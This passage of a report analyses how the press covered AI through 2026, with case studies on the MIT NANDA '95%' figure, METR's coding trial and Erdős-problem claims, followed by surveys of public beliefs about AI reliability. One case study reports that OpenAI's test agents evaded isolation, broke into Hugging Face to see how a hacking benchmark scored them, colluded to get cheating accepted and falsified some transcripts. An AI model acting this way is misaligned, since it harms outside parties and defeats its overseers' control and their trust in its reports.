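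The model predicts one peak in AI news coverage, one slump and then a calm recovery. The newspaper counts fell from the 1980s to 1995, peaked in 2019 and surged much higher in 2023. A defender of the model could reasonably attribute each rise to a different technology, with chatbots starting a new cycle in 2022. But this makes the model hard to test, because anyone can explain an unexpected peak as the start of a new cycle.

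Vicsek and colleagues cite research on other technologies that raises two more problems. Hype and disappointment can occur at the same time, with small booms and slumps inside larger ones, and the amount of coverage can change without a matching change in its enthusiasm.

In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) found a similar separation in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Paluch used software that counts positive and negative words, along with a second word list for hopeful and fearful language about the future. Between 2018 and 2024, the general tone became slightly more negative, while language about the future became slightly more positive. Over the same years, the number of articles in Vicsek and colleagues' three newspapers peaked, fell and then surged.

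The changes in wording were small. Tone became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about 0.2 over the whole period. If the scores follow a bell curve, an article from the end of the period has about a 56% chance of being more negative than one from the beginning. The comparison of software with human coders showed that word counts are a crude measure of tone.

### Simon's shorter cycle

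Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, described a faster cycle in *How the media is covering ChatGPT* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023). A new technology arrives with large promises. Coverage then splits between predictions that it will ruin an industry or democracy and predictions that it will bring a utopia. After a few months, journalists turn to what the technology is actually doing, and the cycle cools.

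Some of the later data fit this account. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, from the media-monitoring company CARMA, summarizes the company's study of 12,000 articles from 2025. Optimism rose around model launches, conferences and large investments, then faded. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines, found peaks in October 2024 and January 2025 and a gradual decline by the middle of 2025. It also describes a shift from hype toward more balanced coverage, although positive headlines outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one across the year.

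ChatGPT had more than a million users within days of its release on 30 November 2022, but online news sites didn't cover it heavily until January and February 2023. By then Microsoft was building ChatGPT into its search engine and Google had announced a rival.

This delay also weakens one of Paluch's tests. Paluch compared the trend in tone in the 30 days before ChatGPT's release with the trend in the 30 days after and found no significant overall change. The second period ended in late December, before most of the coverage appeared. Paluch found a downturn in tone after the release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in May 2020. But the following 30 days also included the pandemic and the protests over the murder of George Floyd, which could have made articles on almost any subject more negative.

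The last step in Simon's account, a calmer and better-informed phase, has the least support. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Simon said that coverage still concentrates on big releases and underestimates the effects AI is already having. Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, said that reporters seldom go back to ask whether a product worked or people adopted it. The calmer phase would depend on that kind of reporting. New models also arrive so often that coverage of one story may be intensifying while coverage of another calms down, so total coverage might never settle even if Simon is right about each story.

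### The year before ChatGPT

If press coverage closely followed the technology, disappointed coverage should come before or during periods of slow progress. Vicsek and colleagues coded articles from 2021 and 2022 and found that disappointment was more common than hype. Those articles are a good test because we know how the technology developed afterward.

One sample of 208 articles ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In one article, the *Wall Street Journal* reported researchers' view that "it is now time to reset expectations". Some writers expected AI to improve in small steps, and others welcomed its slow progress because it would protect jobs. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AI that matches people in all areas) hardly appeared, and usually as examples of overhyping.

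The critical articles weren't necessarily wrong about the AI of the time, which was unreliable, as was ChatGPT. But Vicsek told Corvinus University of Budapest that generative AI, which produces text and images, was technologically mature well before 2022 and that the press gave it limited attention. If so, journalists had missed a change that was already under way, and part of the jump in late 2022 was in what the public could try for itself.

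After the disappointment of 1988, by contrast, coverage shrank for another seven years, and computers that could recognize everyday objects well took more than two decades to arrive. In the other case, a breakthrough came shortly after the gloomy coverage. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they show that gloomy coverage doesn't reliably predict slow progress.

### Late 2025: a bubble and a supposed stall

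A similar mood returned in August 2025, when OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, disappointed many users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "totally screwed up" the release and then talked to reporters about a bubble. Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *‘It’s almost tragic’* on 24 August that the backlash was validating Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry. By 10 October, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) was connecting disappointment with GPT-5 to warnings of an AI bubble from the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund.

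Talk of an AI bubble rose at different times among different groups. Google searches for "AI bubble" peaked in late August and later fell to 15% of that level, according to Deutsche Bank figures reported by AllMind. Influencers' posts about the bubble on X almost tripled in October, according to GlobalData's *Influencer discussions on AI bubble surge 200% on X*. Executives and analysts took up the phrase later still. It appeared in five transcripts of earnings calls and investor events in the third quarter of 2025 and 42 in the fourth, according to the news aggregator Briefly.

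The coverage mixed three claims that can be true or false separately:

- **AI companies' shares cost too much.** Jerome Powell, chair of the US central bank, answered this one by pointing out that today's leading companies, unlike many in the dot-com boom, make profits, as Fortune (2025) reported in October. By March 2026 an analyst was telling Fortune (2026) that on one measure the bubble might already have burst, because technology shares had become cheaper relative to earnings.
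- **Businesses gain little from AI.** A critic told DW (2025) that many people used it but that it was "not being used for tasks that directly contribute to value production".
- **AI has stopped improving.** This is the only one of the three claims about capability, and it was wrong. By May 2026 the best models were outgrowing METR's tests.

Investors can lose money on a technology that works, as they did when the dot-com bubble burst even though the internet kept growing. But readers told that the AI bubble was about to burst could easily have concluded that AI didn't work.

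The mood also seems to have affected how people interpreted the facts. On 9 September, Fortune (2025) observed that investors were reacting badly to news they might have ignored, or even welcomed, a few months earlier. If journalists did the same, coverage could have become more negative without any change in AI.

The bubble was still a minor theme overall. CARMA classified 69% of the 2025 coverage of AI investment as positive, compared with 57% of all AI coverage. Those figures are for the whole year, though, so coverage could still have turned more negative in the autumn.

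### 2026: from disappointment to alarm

On 14 December 2025, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Sees AI Bubble Coming* (2025) reported growing doubts about whether the AI boom could last. Within two months, the main worry was that AI worked too well. In early February, Matt Shumer, an AI executive, published an essay warning office workers about their jobs and comparing the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay had 85 million views on X. According to Evans (2026), a technology analyst, Shumer argued that the latest models were practically a second generation of AI and that everything had changed since the previous autumn. If he was right, the change began while commentators were discussing an AI winter.

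Later that month Citrini, a small research firm, published a scenario in which, by 2028, AI agents had replaced much of the white-collar workforce and consumer spending had collapsed. Share prices fell. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) noted that fears about cheap Chinese competition or an AI bubble had caused earlier sell-offs, while this one was partly due to "a self-published work of fiction".

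Skeptics responded immediately. Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, argued that the panic lacked evidence. The Star's *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble* (2026) called both the earlier euphoria and the new fear unjustified. The older worry about wasted investment also persisted. Evans described people who worried about that and about AI's destructive power in the same week, a combination that a single curve of rising and falling expectations can't represent.

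The best figures on tone for these months come from Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, CARMA's follow-up to its study of 2025.

| Measure | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive coverage | 57% | 47% |
| Factual or balanced coverage | 30% | 25% |
| Negative coverage | 13% | 28% |
| Opportunities, as a share of all mentions of opportunities and risks | 72% | 67% |

The negative share more than doubled, though positive coverage remained the largest group. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 study covered 37 national markets and the 2026 study covered 45. CARMA also sells communications advice, and its report gives no agreement scores for the coding.

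Sanchis also found that critics had moved from questioning AI's potential to questioning how people were using it, especially in crime, war and the workplace. A negative article in 2022 typically gave readers the impression that AI was weaker than they had heard, while one in 2026 was more likely to make it seem powerful and dangerous. Both kinds of article lower an average tone score, but they push readers' beliefs about what AI can do in opposite directions.

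Fear of human extinction was not among the four leading themes Sanchis identified for the first half of the year. By mid-September, the danger of AI was the top story on American evening news, according to Bonilla's *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026). Bonilla, who writes for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" and praised CBS for letting viewers decide. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) made a similar complaint and noted that President Trump had called the extinction fears a "hoax".

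The French critic Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, listed the triggers of the alarm as a hacking incident attributed to a "civilization" of machines, a prophecy by an industry whistleblower, and published odds of extinction. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blamed technology companies for persuading the press to spread doomsday stories. Bonilla and Prévost also thought the alarm served the industry. In Ireland, Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage gave readers too few answers.

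These columns are good evidence that alarm was prominent in September, but they don't reliably show how much there was, because critics choose the worst examples. CARMA's figures stop in June, so they don't cover September.

### Does the mood follow what AI can do?

The amount of coverage responds to events the public can see, such as product launches, though sometimes after a delay. The tone of coverage is much less closely tied to what AI can do. The press was disappointed before the breakthrough of 2022 and again in late 2025, while models were improving. In 2026, coverage became more negative because more capable AI gave people more to fear.

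In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found that the North American articles leaned most toward cautionary tales. Journalists in all four regions were writing about broadly the same technology, so its abilities alone can't explain the difference.

### What a time series can and cannot show

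A record of coverage over time shows the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. For example, a story published in September can't have caused a change in opinion the previous June. But the record can't show that coverage changed anyone's mind, because journalists and the public may both be reacting to the same events.

Fast and Horvitz checked whether their newspaper trends matched public opinion. They trained a program to recognize fear of losing control of AI in the *Times* and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. The fear followed a similar trend in both places. Reddit users may have picked it up from newspapers, but they and journalists had also heard warnings from famous people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Five years of data can't tell these explanations apart.

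Coverage and opinion can also move in opposite directions. Sanchis reports that public trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026 while signs of trust in AI declined in media coverage, and suggests that everyday use now matters more than headlines. The figures are evidence against the idea that the public simply copies the tone of the press. The press may still have had an effect, because trust might have risen further if coverage had been more favorable.

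Changes in the amount of coverage can mislead too. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks harm involving AI, notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Suppose a newspaper's reports of AI accidents rise from 50 to 90 a year while its AI articles rise from 1,000 to 3,000. Accident reports have nearly doubled, but their share has dropped from 5% to 3%. Someone who remembers every accident report may become more worried, even though a random selection of AI articles would include proportionally fewer of them.

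Few people read much news about AI. The Pew Research Center (2025) looked at the web pages people visited over a month and found that about half (52%) opened at least one news page containing an AI-related term, but most of those pages mentioned AI only in passing.

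## Case studies: how particular AI results and incidents were reported

This section compares the headlines of four stories that drew wide attention between July 2025 and August 2026 with the documents they reported on. Famous cases can show how errors arise, but not how common they are. Measuring that would require checking a random sample of AI stories against their sources.

### "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing"

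In the summer of 2025, four people connected with NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops technical standards for AI agents, wrote *The GenAI Divide*, a report on how companies were using generative AI (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They then estimated how many organizations had reached each stage of adoption with general chatbots and with tools built for a particular business task.

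| Share of organizations that had | General chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The famous figure comes from the bottom right of this table. Only 5% of organizations had succeeded with a task-specific tool, but most of the other 95% had never tried one. Among the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. The standard for success was also high, because users or executives had to credit the tool with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that helped a little counted as a failure.

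The sample was small. According to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the 5% probably rests on the 52 interviews alone. If so, it represents two or three organizations, and the 20% represents about ten. Three successes in 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 16%, and three in ten with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, so the 25% success rate that critics prefer is no more certain than the 5%. Challapally and colleagues called their figures "directionally accurate" and warned that sample sizes and definitions of success varied.

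Estrada (2025) brought the report to a wide audience on 18 August, in a Fortune article headlined "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Three days later, Axios' *MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors* (2025) put the share of organizations getting "zero return" at 95%. Rao (2025) followed in Semafor with *AI fails to bring businesses returns, report says*. Estrada and Rao also overstated the study's size. Estrada gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, and Rao described the 300 public projects as 300 organizations.

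Journalists took the 95% figure from the report itself. Challapally and colleagues state in their summary that 95% of organizations get no return and that only 5% of pilots make millions, and they later refer to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". These are three different claims, and the table supports none of them. Axios repeated the first accurately. Because the headline matched the summary, a reporter would have had to check it against the chart to find the problem. Few could check the summary or the chart at first because, according to Wiblin, the link to the report led to a form for requesting a copy.

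Estrada's article did contain a clue. It put the success rate of purchased tools at about 67% and that of tools built in-house at a third of that, or roughly 22%. No mixture of 67% and 22% comes out at 5%. (The figure for in-house tools was itself a slip, since Challapally and colleagues had put it at about 33%, which is half as often.)

A reader of these headlines would probably conclude that AI rarely works in business and that the technology is weak. Challapally and colleagues concluded that the models were good enough but the tools built on them didn't learn from feedback or fit into people's work. They also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used chatbots, often without official approval.

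Investors seem to have drawn the gloomier conclusion. *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% and Palantir's nearly 10%. Altman's warning came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall the report caused.

Fortune itself soon published a more careful account. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, explained that the report attributed the failures mostly to how companies used AI, and added context missing from the first story. In 2023 the consulting firm Capgemini had found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and share prices had not reacted. Kahn pointed out that NANDA might benefit if companies believed that existing AI tools were failing and that agents would fix the problem. But the new headline still contained the 95% figure, and the article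 repeated the inflated sample size.

Other corrections came mainly from specialists. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticized the figure within days. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) mentioned the critics in its headline but opened by repeating that 95% of pilots never reach production. Wiblin's detailed rebuttal came six months after the original story, when Forbes, The Hill, *Harvard Business Review* and dozens of others had already repeated the claim.

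Later surveys gave very different numbers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, three-quarters of more than 800 senior leaders at large American companies reported positive returns on AI. One of the researchers advised taking that "with a pinch of salt" because the leaders were describing their own companies. In a 2026 McKinsey survey covered in ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, 37% saw some effect on earnings, the same share as the year before. The three surveys measured success differently, so they don't directly contradict one another, and none of them shows that 95% of pilots fail.

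### Programmers who worked more slowly with AI

METR's trial of AI coding tools was much stronger research. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the open-source projects involved. The programmers completed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most programmers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from the first half of 2025.

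Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The estimate is rough because the study had so few people and tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40% longer. Although the programmers knew the work extremely well, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

*Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025) quotes METR's description of the result as "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting". The trial did not test beginners, people working on unfamiliar code, or people starting a program from scratch. AI might help more in all of those situations, because an expert on a project has less to learn from a chatbot.

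The headlines differed in how much of this they kept. The Ars Technica headline was "Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower" (Orland, 2025). The past tense and the words "open source" keep the claim close to what METR tested. The Register's headline was "AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster, study finds", which sounds like a permanent fact about all programmers. The Decoder (2025) wrote more cautiously that AI coding "can make developers slower even if they feel faster".

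Readers who saw only The Register's version could easily have decided that AI was useless for programming. A post on a Bucknell University site, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, reused the headline. Its writer wanted the paper to reach the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies hoping to shrink their workforces with AI, and called such executives "out of touch with reality". The trial measured what one generation of tools did for 16 experts, so it can't support a conclusion about whole workforces.

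In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, and it published early results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

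The first trial produced a surprising number that fit in a headline, while the second produced two estimates, neither clearly different from zero, and an explanation of why both were probably too low. Even an editor who wanted to correct the record would have struggled to justify the headline "AI now makes programmers faster." But anyone still citing the 19% figure in 2026 as a fact about current AI was relying on a test of tools that METR itself no longer considered representative.

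### Two stories about Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems when he died in 1996. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, people at OpenAI used GPT-5 to search for answers to the open ones.

A claim about GPT-5 grew stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil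 deleted the post.

The outlets that covered the episode led with the correction. TechCrunch's headline was *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*, borrowing a word from Demis Hassabis, the head of rival Google DeepMind. Sherwood News described OpenAI as "smacked down". Fortune (2025) asked whether the model had solved famously difficult problems and answered "Well…". Readers of these outlets probably got an accurate account of Weil's mistake, but might also have concluded that GPT-5 had done nothing useful. It had found solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, which is a real ability, though a different one from proving something new.

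Seven months later, on 20 May, OpenAI (2026) made another announcement about an Erdős problem, and this one was correct. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that this maximum is *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. One of OpenAI's internal models disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with about *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

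The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This makes little difference at ordinary sizes, since a million raised to the power 0.014 is only about 1.2. But the factor grows without limit, which is enough to refute the conjecture. *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), a summary of the announcement, lists Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman among the outside mathematicians who verified the proof.

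This time the headlines stated the result as fact. Ars Technica published *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), and *Nature*'s headline, as reposted in *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture*, was "AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge". "Solved" is slightly too strong, because the disproof did not settle how fast the number of pairs can grow. Otherwise a reader would come away with a true belief about what AI can do at its best. Readers are more likely to be wrong about which AI produced the result. The model was not available to the public, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* mentions, so the result told readers little about the chatbot on their phones.

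The October blunder may well have made the May result harder to believe, since both claims came from the same company and concerned the same mathematician's problems. But someone who knew about the outside checks had little reason to doubt the new proof because of the earlier mistake.

A hypothetical example shows how much the checks matter. Suppose a reader believed 80% of OpenAI's mathematical announcements before October, but only 40% afterward. If all the reader learns in May is that OpenAI has announced a proof, the blunder has halved their confidence in it. But suppose the reader also learns that leading mathematicians have checked and endorsed the proof, and that such an endorsement is 50 times as likely for a correct proof as for a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 50, which raises their confidence from 40% to about 97%, compared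 with 99.5% if they had started at 80%. Readers therefore regain almost all of the lost confidence, but only if they hear about the checking.

OpenAI seems to have handled the second announcement with this in mind. Ars Technica reported that the company gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions. Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Some of those who verified the proof had publicly criticized the October claim, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years*. Their earlier criticism made their endorsement more credible. The press showed no sign of hesitating. Nobody surveyed ordinary readers before and after, so we don't know whether they hesitated.

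### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, and they had spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

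The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work in isolation, had used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, was scoring them. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) described agents working together for days to get the scoring system to accept cheating.

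Fortune covered the findings the same day. The headline on Forlini (2026) was "OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face", and a caption described the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. The Decoder used the milder terms "incident" and "AI agent misbehavior".

"Rogue" is a fair word for software that does something its operators had forbidden, but to many readers it also suggests hostility toward people or toward Hugging Face. The investigators describe a motive closer to that of a student who breaks into the school office to see the marking scheme. A reader who learned that would have reason to worry less about malice, but might worry more about reliability, because about 58% of the agents on the message board joined in, if the counts are right.

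However, that 58% isn't a base rate, which would give the number of such incidents as a share of all the occasions when one could have happened, including the many test runs that never made the news. Without a base rate, someone who reads "OpenAI's agents attacked a company" can't tell whether the break-in was a one-in-ten event or a one-in-a-million event.

Journalists could not have looked up how often such incidents happened. According to The Decoder, METR argued that independent researchers would need far more access to settle such questions, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents. The agents' records were also an imperfect guide, because 7% of the transcripts investigators examined had been falsified, according to noze. A careful journalist could still have told readers that the frequency was unknown.

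Of the four cases, this one had the best follow-up. The investigation got its own headlines, and Forlini's headline also advertised a list of what OpenAI had still not disclosed. But the account of the motive came more than six weeks after the attack, so readers had plenty of time to form their own ideas about it.

### The errors that recur

Five errors account for most of what went wrong in these cases.

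| Error | Example | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow result made general | Sixteen experts on familiar projects became "developers" | Whom and what did the researchers test? |
| A percentage moved to a different group | 5% of all organizations became 5% of pilots | A percentage of what? |
| One model standing for all AI | Tools from early 2025 became "AI coding tools" | Which system, and from when? |
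| An interested party's claim reported as a finding | A report by developers of AI agents became "the MIT study" | Who gains from it, and who else has checked it? |
| An incident told without a base rate | The break-in appeared without the number of uneventful tests | How often does this happen, and out of how many chances? |

Reports that treat one model as representative of all AI can make the technology look better or worse than it is. Coverage of an outdated coding tool makes current ones look weak, while coverage of an unreleased mathematical model makes ordinary chatbots look brilliant. David Reid, an AI professor whom Nielsen quotes, rated media reporting on AI about two out of ten and complained that journalists "think of it as a single entity".

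A famous institution's name can make a claim look like independent research even when the people making it stand to gain from it. Two of the four people behind the NANDA report worked at MIT, and the other two were a Microsoft product manager and a startup founder. Wiblin found that all four were developing AI agents or systems for running them. The report recommended technology of that kind. Reporters are used to discounting what a company says about its own product, as they did with Weil's post, but they had less reason to be suspicious of a university report that made AI look bad.

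Working conditions in newsrooms help these errors spread. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, told Straight Arrow News that social media has a "swarming effect" on journalists, who feel that everyone is discussing a story because their own feeds are full of it. Marisa Porto added that being even a day late can hurt a story. A reporter with an hour to write up a story on the NANDA report that a rival had already published had little chance of obtaining the report, let alone comparing its summary with its chart.

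The errors pushed readers in different directions. Someone who believed both the 95% headline and Weil's post would have trusted AI too little in business and too much in mathematics.

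## Surveys of what people believe about AI reliability

A survey can reveal mistaken beliefs about AI only if its questions have right answers. Pollsters have often asked people whether AI makes mistakes, but they have rarely asked how many it makes.

### Most Americans know that AI makes mistakes

One of the most detailed surveys on the subject is *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults through a web panel between 7 and 16 October 2025. They describe the sample as nationally representative. Respondents read a short description of generative AI and rated how far they agreed with various statements. The table paraphrases seven of these statements and combines all degrees of agreement into one figure and all degrees of disagreement into another.

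| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive AI answer might still be wrong | 74.4% | 20.5% | 5.1% | True |
| AI may answer a factual question wrongly | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.3% | True |
| AI with an internet connection never makes things up | 8.6% | 23.7% | 67.6% | False |
| With a well-written prompt, AI always tells the truth | 18.0% | 31.1% | 50.9% | False |
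| AI makes things up only when someone misuses it | 14.9% | 36.4% | 48.7% | False |
| Generative AI can produce reliable content | 48.8% | 25.3% | 26.0% | Depends on the standard |
| Generative AI can tell true from false | 25.6% | 25.9% | 48.4% | Partly true |

On all five statements with a clear answer, far more people were right than wrong. On each one, more people also chose "neither" than gave the wrong answer. If these respondents are typical, few Americans think chatbots are infallible, but roughly a fifth to a third have no firm view.

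The most common mistake was believing that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer. People who believe this can still know that AI makes errors, because they can blame the errors on careless users. They would be most overconfident when they had written their own prompt carefully.

Only 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up. So at least 28% of the sample agreed that a definitive answer might be wrong without agreeing that they had heard about hallucinations. Some probably learned from experience, since 53.3% said they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real. Eom and colleagues did not ask where people had heard about hallucinations, so the survey can't separate the influence of news from that of friends or social media. A web panel also leaves out people who are never online, which probably makes the public look better informed than it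 is.

### Knowing that errors happen but not how often

People should agree that a chatbot's definitive answer might be wrong whether they think it errs once in a thousand answers or half the time. The 74.4% who agreed could include people with either view and everyone in between, so the figure is weak evidence of how closely people's expectations match chatbots' actual error rates.

The statement about reliable content mixes capability with reliability. Someone who thinks chatbots get a third of their facts wrong might agree that they *can* produce reliable content, while someone who thinks they get 5% wrong might disagree because 5% is too many. The statement is literally true, since the best model in the Google team's exam of easy questions was wrong on only about 2% of single tries. The 26% who disagreed either underrated AI or had a stricter standard in mind.

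A quarter of respondents agreed with the statement about telling true from false and half disagreed, but neither group is clearly wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* shows that models can separate their correct answers from their errors well above chance, though far from perfectly.

### How people think chatbots work

People might judge AI better if they understood how it produces an answer. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research tested that understanding in an August 2025 poll of 2,301 US adults (margin of error 3.2 percentage points). Searchlight's analysis covered attitudes, but it also published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, used that data to analyze the questions about knowledge.

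Nearly everyone (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 39% knew that they learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down the rules. When the pollsters asked what a chatbot does when someone puts a question to it, people chose these answers:

- It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%.
- It guesses what words should come next, using patterns it has learned (the correct answer): 28%.
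- It follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%.
- A person in the background writes the answer: 6%.

Random guessing would have produced 25% correct answers. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.

The blog post argues that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much. This is plausible, since people don't expect a database to invent a court case, but the post doesn't compare their trust with other people's. Their belief has also become less wrong, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. And knowing how chatbots work doesn't tell anyone how often they err, because a model that guesses the next word could be right half the time or 98% of the time.

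About half of respondents (51%) chose the correct meaning of "hallucination". Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Some of the correct answers must have been guesses. If the question offered four options and everyone who didn't know picked one at random, only about 35% knew the meaning. That is close to the 39.7% in the Wisconsin survey who said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating. Chatbot users were no more likely to answer correctly than non-users (49% and 52%, a gap well within the margin of error).

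In the Searchlight poll, 42% had never used a chatbot. Two months later, 53.3% of the Wisconsin sample said AI had given them a convincing wrong answer. Many of them were probably thinking of the AI summaries that now appear above search results. If they meant only chatbots, and both samples represent the same public, more than nine in ten people who had ever used a chatbot had noticed such an error. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and 13% aren't sure how often they see them. People may therefore have had very different products in mind when they answered questions about "AI".

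### Users trust AI more than the public does

The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) about using AI for information (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025, *Generative AI and News Report 2025*). Its next survey added Australia, Finland and Norway (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). The share of people who had used AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026.

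In 2026, 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions said they trusted the answers. A year earlier, 50% of people who had come across AI answers in search results trusted them. These figures don't show that trust rose by 25 points, because people who ask a chatbot a question have chosen to rely on AI, while search summaries appear whether or not readers want them.

The general public is warier. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026. It recruits its panel by random selection, unlike the online panels. About half (49%) had little or no confidence that chatbots and AI search results give people reliable facts, down from about two-thirds in 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

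AI models improved greatly over those two years, so greater confidence was reasonable. But the survey can't show whether Americans became better calibrated, because "reliable" could mean right 80% of the time to one person and 99% to another. The gap between users and everyone else also doesn't prove that using AI builds trust, since people who distrust chatbots have less reason to use them.

Small differences between surveys can also change the results substantially. Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers. In another Reuters Institute survey from the same year, trust was 44% among people who get news from chatbots, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The surveys covered different countries and may have worded the question differently. The 28-point gap between two surveys from the same institute is a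 good reason not to read much into a single trust figure.

People can trust an AI answer without thinking it better than the alternatives. When the Reuters Institute asked why people used AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Many people also trust AI for some things and not others. In the 2025 survey, many said they checked AI answers about health or politics against other sources. An Alabama businessman who told Fortune "I just don't think AI produces truth" used ChatGPT almost every day to draft marketing emails but would never ask it about the presidential election.

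That may be a good attempt at discrimination, in the statistical sense, but checking would require comparing the chatbot's record on elections with its record on other subjects.

### How often chatbots guess

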